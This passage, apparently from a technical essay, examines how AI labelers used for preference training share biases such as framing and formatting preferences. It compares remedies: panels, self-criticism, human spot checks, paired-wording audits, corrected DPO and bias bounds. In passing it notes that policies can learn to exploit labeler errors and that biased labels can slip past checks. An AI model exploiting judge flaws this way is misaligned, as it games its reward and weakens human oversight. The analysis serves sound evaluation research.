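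A little statistics shows what limits a panel. If $k$ labelers have errors of the same typical size $\sigma$, and each pair of labelers has correlation $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

If the labelers' biases are uncorrelated, using three labelers cuts the error by 42%. With a correlation of 0.5, three labelers cut it by 18%, and even an unlimited number would cut it by only 29%. The results from Vaugrante and Hagendorff correspond to a correlation of a little over 0.1 when prompts and scales could differ, and of roughly 0.3 for sentiment and 0.5 for toxicity when all three models shared them. The calculation is rough because it assumes the biases are centred on zero and equally spread. But it suggests that a shared prompt makes different models err in the same direction, as one would expect if the prompt causes some of the error. This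 also fits the finding of Ding and colleagues that a vote among three labelers could not fully correct a shift caused by their shared rubric.

Models can also share a bias that doesn't come from the prompt. Soumik gave the five labelers pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted with markdown, which produces headings, bold text and lists. Four of the five, from Google, Anthropic and Meta, strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A majority vote among these labelers would usually choose the formatted version too.

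### When most of the panel accepts wrong answers

Panels do worst when nearly every member makes the same mistake. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by school students. Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A simple majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

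The judges' errors do not appear to be independent. If each of 14 judges had a separate 25% chance of rejecting an invalid item, at least seven would reject it about 4% of the time, and at least four would do so about 48% of the time. When Jain and colleagues let any four judges veto an item, the panel caught 30.9% of invalid items. The majority vote did better than independence predicts and the veto did worse, as happens when judges detect the same obvious faults and miss the same subtle ones. The comparison is approximate because the judges' individual detection rates varied.

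The veto rule still did better than majority voting, and the panel recognised 95.5% of valid feedback under it. But it worked only because the researchers knew that the judges tended to accept too much. A developer who doesn't know whether a frame favours action or inaction can't tell which side should have the veto. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to choose the threshold of four, and a separate correction based on such labels did even better.

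In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate quality from shared bias without human labels. They attribute correlated errors to confounders, which are hidden influences such as length, style and common training data. Their method examines how the scores of many labelers vary together and splits the shared variation into several factors. It treats one factor as quality, by default the one that explains the most shared variation, and excludes the rest from the final score as confounders.

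With 11 to 20 small labelers, the method cut error by up to 26.8% compared with majority voting. On the dataset with that result, simple averaging already did much better than voting, and the method improved on averaging by about 9%. On five of six classification and preference datasets, one of the method's two versions was the most accurate, but the better version varied by dataset. On one of the six, the weaker version was right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for a majority vote.

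A framing bias would be a hard case for this approach. If every labeler answers the same question and its wording shifts their scores by similar amounts, the bias affects the whole panel just as the quality of the replies does, and the two cannot be separated using the scores alone. Giving labelers different frames would help, because the bias would then vary across the panel while the quality of the replies stayed the same.

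### Warnings and self-criticism

A developer can also tell the labeler about the bias. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, compared two ways of doing this with three models and seven biases, including preferences for longer answers, confident phrasing and invented citations. In one, they used the prompt to warn the labeler about the bias before it judged. In the other, the labeler gave a verdict, criticised it for signs of the bias and judged again.

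Self-criticism improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, by up to 15 points. It helped all three models resist invented citations, but an advance warning helped more. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the answer with the false citation 106 times out of 500. Self-criticism corrected 26.4% of these errors, while a warning corrected 58.5%. Claude's self-criticism often identified the citation as fake but still called the verdict unbiased. Warnings were less reliable against other biases, and they slightly lowered Claude's consistency when the order of the answers was swapped.

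Yin and colleagues studied biases that come from features of an answer that a labeler can look for, such as a citation, and did not test question wording. A labeler that sees only the "approve" question has no comparable clue, because nothing in the prompt shows how it would have answered the "oppose" question. It could imagine the other question, but asking it directly takes about as much work. Their tests also used answers with known errors or, for some biases, established human preferences. In a disputed dilemma, the labeler has less to check its verdict against.

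### From corrected labels to a trained policy

Apart from the mixed principles and the swapped orders, researchers tested these remedies (repeated voting, mixed-model panels, balanced examples, confounder-aware aggregation and self-criticism) only on labels. They measured accuracy, agreement with people or average bias, but did not train a policy on the corrected labels.

Higher accuracy at one stage of training does not guarantee a better policy. When Lee and colleagues compared a plain labeler prompt with a detailed one, people preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt, even though the reward model from the plain prompt matched human preferences more often (77.9% vs. 74.2%).

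A developer who compares prompts only by accuracy can also miss a change in the direction of the errors, and errors in a consistent direction build up over rounds. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models mark answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect. Accuracy was 96.6% with short prompts and 96.0% with long, detailed ones. But 81.3% of the errors under the short prompts were wrong answers marked correct, compared with 52.4% under the long ones.

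Adding a few training runs to the experiment proposed earlier, which trains separate policies on "approve" and "oppose" labels, could test both remedies. Researchers would train one pair of policies on single votes, another pair on majorities of five, and a fifth policy on the average of the answers to the two questions. If the arithmetic carries over to training, the policies trained on majorities should differ from each other more than those trained on single votes, at least on close dilemmas. The policy trained on the average should fall between the two trained on single votes. It would still share any lean that the labeler has under both questions, and researchers would need a standard from outside the labeler to find that lean.

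## Whether human spot checks catch and correct the drift

Human labels can supply that outside standard. In a spot check, people label a small sample of the pairs that the AI labeler has already judged. The developer can compare the two sets of labels to detect a bias, and can use the measured difference to correct the unchecked labels.

### How many labels a check needs

Suppose people disagree with the labeler on 10% of pairs in the first round and 13% in a later one. To tell two such rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, apart, the developer needs roughly this many human labels in each round:

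$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a change from 10% to 13% takes about 1,800 labels per round. At the 2023 price of $0.67 per human label, both rounds together would cost about $2,400, which a large developer can easily afford. But a check of 200 pairs per round would detect the change only about 15% of the time.

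Detecting a smaller change, such as a rise from 10% to 11%, takes far more labels, about 14,700 per round. A framing bias may well be this small overall, because it mostly affects close pairs. If one pair in ten is a close dilemma and the frame reverses a tenth of those labels, only 1% of all labels change. The developer can avoid much of this dilution by sampling close dilemmas more heavily.

The disagreement rate can also stay the same while a bias grows. Suppose the labeler and the reviewers disagree on 10% of pairs, with the labeler favouring inaction in 5% and action in 5%. If a frame changes the split to 7% and 3%, the disagreement rate is still 10%, but the labels now lean 4 points towards inaction. Counting the disagreements in each direction would reveal this with about 490 checked pairs, whereas the overall rate would not reveal it with any number. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly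 estimates a judge's true and false positive rates separately on a small labeled set before testing a model against a standard.

Even that count can miss a bias if the reviewers read the same question as the labeler. People's moral judgments also shift with wording, though less than most models'. If the "approve" question moves the labeler 10 points towards inaction and the reviewers 5 points in the same direction, the comparison shows a bias of only 5 points. To avoid this, the developer could give each wording to half the reviewers, or ask them which reply gives better advice.

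### Checking the same pairs in both wordings

A paired-wording audit is more sensitive. The labeler judges each pair of replies twice, once with "approve" in the question and once with "oppose", and the developer counts how often the preferred reply changes and in which direction. Because each pair is compared with itself, differences in difficulty between pairs don't obscure the effect of the wording.

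Suppose changing the verb reverses the verdict on 5% of pairs, 4% towards inaction and 1% towards action. The developer can detect this 3-point lean by testing both wordings on the same set of about 430 pairs, compared with the roughly 4,400 per wording calculated earlier for separate sets. If another 10% of verdicts change at random, equally in both directions, the paired audit needs about 1,300 pairs.

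Auditors don't need to know the right verdict, which matters for moral questions. Two people can disagree about whether to kill the injured deer and still agree that a labeler shouldn't favour killing it when the question uses one verb and oppose killing it when the question uses the other.

People need to confirm that the two wordings mean the same thing, which can be difficult. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested judges with edits meant to preserve meaning. Two of the five planned types of edit failed because human readers did not agree closely enough that the edits left the meaning unchanged. About one competent reader in three thought that making a reference more precise changes what a sentence claims. The paper's stability scores are also upper limits, since testing more kinds of edit can only uncover more failures.

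Comparing paired wordings cannot reveal a lean that is the same under both, so the developer still needs human labels to detect it. On questions without an agreed answer, the developer can compare the labeler's choices with the share of people who prefer each reply. If the labeler chooses inaction 60% of the time under either wording and human reviewers choose it 50% of the time, they differ by 10 percentage points, although that alone doesn't show that the reviewers are right.

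### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Replacing only the checked labels does little to reduce the bias. If people relabel 500 pairs out of 50,000, the other 99% keep their bias, and 1% is far below the roughly 9% that stopped growth in the earlier succession example. Statistical correction is more effective because it uses the 500 human labels to estimate the bias in the rest.

The basic method is prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its simplest form:

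$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the labeler's average on a large set, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the labeler's and the human's verdicts on the $j$-th of $m$ checked pairs. Suppose the labeler prefers inaction in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, the labeler prefers inaction 61% of the time and people prefer it 52% of the time. The estimated bias is 9 points, so the corrected average is 51%.

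The estimate is correct on average for any sample size, as long as the checked pairs are a random sample of the same kind of data. If the labeler and the reviewers disagree on 15% of the checked pairs, the margin of error is 3.4 points, compared with 4.4 points using the 500 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the labeler would take about 810 human labels.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves an upper limit on this saving. For yes–no verdicts on randomly sampled items, the AI labeler can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. A correlation of 0.7 allows a factor of about 2, and 0.9 allows about 5. When a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the factor cannot exceed 2. In the paper's experiments, the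 factor rarely exceeded 2 unless a strong judge was evaluating a much weaker model.

These results concern measuring a model's average score, so the limit of 2 may not apply to preference labels. But Dorner and colleagues also show why a high agreement rate is poor evidence that a labeler is unbiased. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can still be biased by 10 percentage points if all its errors go the same way.

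### Correcting the training itself

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to DPO. Their method needs a large set of pairs labeled by a model and a small set labeled by both the model and people. It calculates the usual DPO loss on the large set. On the small set, it calculates the loss once with the model's labels and once with the human labels, and takes the difference as an estimate of the distortion. The policy then trains on the loss with that distortion removed:

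$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\hat z_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\,\big[\ell(\hat z_j)-\ell(z_j)\big]$$

In this formula, $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair, $\hat z$ is the model's label and $z$ is the human label. The weight $w_j$ adjusts for differences between the responses in the two sets. It is higher for responses more typical of the large set, and equals 1 if the same policy generated both sets.

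The term in brackets is zero when the two labels agree and reduces to a constant push towards the reply that people chose when they disagree. If people mostly overrule the labeler in favour of action, these pushes add up and can offset the labeler's lean on similar pairs that nobody checked. The push does not weaken as the policy changes, so a model that memorised the checked pairs could keep lowering its loss without limit. The method's guarantee assumes bounded rewards and a limited class of policies, which rules this out.

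Under those assumptions, the policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at most the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,e_w\right]$$

where $v$ measures the flexibility of the policy class, $\nu$ is the rate of disagreement between model and human labels, and $e_w$ is the error in the weights. The constant $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the weights and the reference policy's probabilities. Reducing disagreement from 20% to 5% halves the middle term, as would collecting four times as many human labels. The guarantee also requires the human-labeled set to cover the kinds of responses found in the large set. A spot check of general conversations that included only a few moral dilemmas would meet this condition poorly.

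To test the method, Xia and colleagues took datasets with trusted labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and restored the correct labels on a random 20% of pairs. In another test, a small model labeled the data and a larger model was used in place of human labelers. The table gives win rates at low temperature, and these rates can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Ordinary DPO, mixed labels (%) | Corrected DPO, mixed labels (%) | DPO, all trusted labels (%) |
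|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, small model as labeler | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

The correction recovered most of the lost performance in the first three tests and about 60% of it in the last. But random flips weaken the signal without favoring either side, whereas a framing bias pushes labels in a particular direction. The small labeler's errors may also have leaned one way, but the researchers did not measure this. The main comparisons also omit a policy trained only on the restored 20%, so they don't show how much the model's labels contributed.

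A second version of the method estimates preference probabilities directly and has the policy generate new responses during training. It helped less on summaries, raising the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, compared with 85.3% when trusted labels were used throughout. Neither version would remove a framing effect that the reviewers share with the labeler, because both treat the human labels as the target.

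### Sending selected pairs to people

In 2023, Lee and colleagues found no measurable gain from adding AI labels to human labels when training a reward model for summaries. The policy trained with both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the researchers had not tried to correct the AI labels.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, reported gains from "hybrid" labeling. "Hybrid" here means a process with several stages in which the model receives standard answers to help it judge, not a mixture of human and AI labels. People checked 500 pairs in each main category. ChatGPT's labels were right for 78% of pairs on open questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. With the standard answers, accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice.

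After training on the original labels, the share of responses that satisfied human evaluators fell by 4.6 points, or 11 responses on a test set of 240 prompts. With hybrid labeling it rose by 2.1 points, or five responses, so the improvement over the starting model could be due to chance. Disputed dilemmas also have no standard answers to give the labeler. The check itself is a better example to follow when auditing moral labels, because it revealed weaknesses in particular categories that an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

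More recent methods select which pairs people see. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label a whole dataset and trained a reward model on those labels. They ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores supported each label, and sent people some of the pairs where support was weak or absent. They gave the human labels extra weight, combined them with the AI labels that had strong support, and repeated the process.

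Targeted human labels for 6% of a dialogue dataset raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs produced about one sixteenth of the gain. Policies trained by DPO on the targeted labels won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting model. The win rate was 52.5% with random checks, 49.2% with AI labels alone and 55.7% with human labels throughout.

However, this selection could miss a framing bias. If the labeler consistently favours inaction, the reward model learns to favour it too, so the biased labels look reliable. The method also flips the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, without human review, so it could reverse correct labels that went against the bias. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the labels that look most reliable, but this sample covers less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch major misalignment.

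*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal limit on errors. The system assigns easy items to a fast model, harder ones to a reasoning model and the most uncertain to people. To set the boundaries between these groups, it collects true labels for a random sample, calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate, and picks the cheapest boundaries that keep this estimate below a chosen limit. On a set of mathematics problems, the method cut labeling costs by 78.5% and kept the error rate below 5%.

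That limit applies only to the number of errors, which could all be in the same direction. A 5% error rate would then shift the average label by 5 points. The method also relies on the models' labels when the models are confident, even though a labeler can be confidently biased.

*CropReward* (2026), a study of how people prefer to crop photographs, had people review every pair but varied the number of reviewers. Five models first voted on each of 106,995 pairs. Two people reviewed a pair if the models all agreed, four if one model disagreed or the votes split three ways with one clear leader, and six if the vote was closer. The reviewers did not see the models' votes and supplied all the final labels. This costs far more than a spot check, but it can expose a bias that all the models share.

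To check for a framing bias, the developer could have people review the pairs on which the labeler's verdict changes with the wording, plus a random sample of the others. The random sample could reveal a bias that appears under both wordings.

### Formal bounds on a measured bias

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, try to limit the effect of a bias without human labels. They make changes that should not affect a judge's scores, such as reformatting a response, and measure the typical movement in the scores, $\Delta$. They then shrink all scores towards a central value and add random noise. The method guarantees that another change of the same kind will move the scores by more than a tolerance $\tau$ with a probability of at most $\delta$. The proof requires

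$$\tau>\Delta\sqrt{2/\delta}$$

With a tolerance of 0.5 and a probability of 1%, the typical movement must be below about 0.035. If rewording moves the scores by 0.35, the scores must be shrunk at least tenfold to meet that limit. On a chatbot benchmark, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings, although the paper gives the tolerance as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in another.

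The proof sets only a maximum for the noise, and any smaller amount also satisfies it, so the protection comes from the shrinking. This makes the method a poor fit for training, because shrinking reduces real differences in quality as much as the bias, and GRPO's rescaling of scores would largely undo the shrinking. The added noise would tend to average out over many pairs, leaving the bias. The guarantee also covers only the batch of responses tested, and only changes whose effects are no larger than those measured.

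### Checks in later rounds

People who check a labeler in the first round learn little about its bias in the fifth, because the policy's responses change. Dorner and colleagues note that a judge's bias can vary widely between the models it evaluates, so the developer has to estimate it again for each one. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* likewise recommends validating a labeler against people on every new kind of data. Each round of training can produce such data, even if the labeler and its prompt stay the same.

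Comparing each round only with the one before can miss a slow drift. If disagreement rises by 1 point per round, from 10% to 15% over five rounds, detecting the first 1-point rise would take about 14,700 labels in each of the two rounds. Detecting the full rise from start to end would take about 680 in each of the two rounds compared. The developer should keep the labels from the first round as a baseline, along with the exact question that the reviewers answered.

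Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives a method for monitoring results continuously without these added false alarms. The method uses the model's judgments to decide which items people should audit. But it estimates the average human label for a single population, and each new policy produces a different population of responses.

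A paired-wording audit takes little enough work to repeat every round. It should reuse the same dilemmas and replies each time, so that a change in the labeler is easy to see. It should also include new replies from the latest policy, which can expose labeler errors that the policy has learned to exploit.
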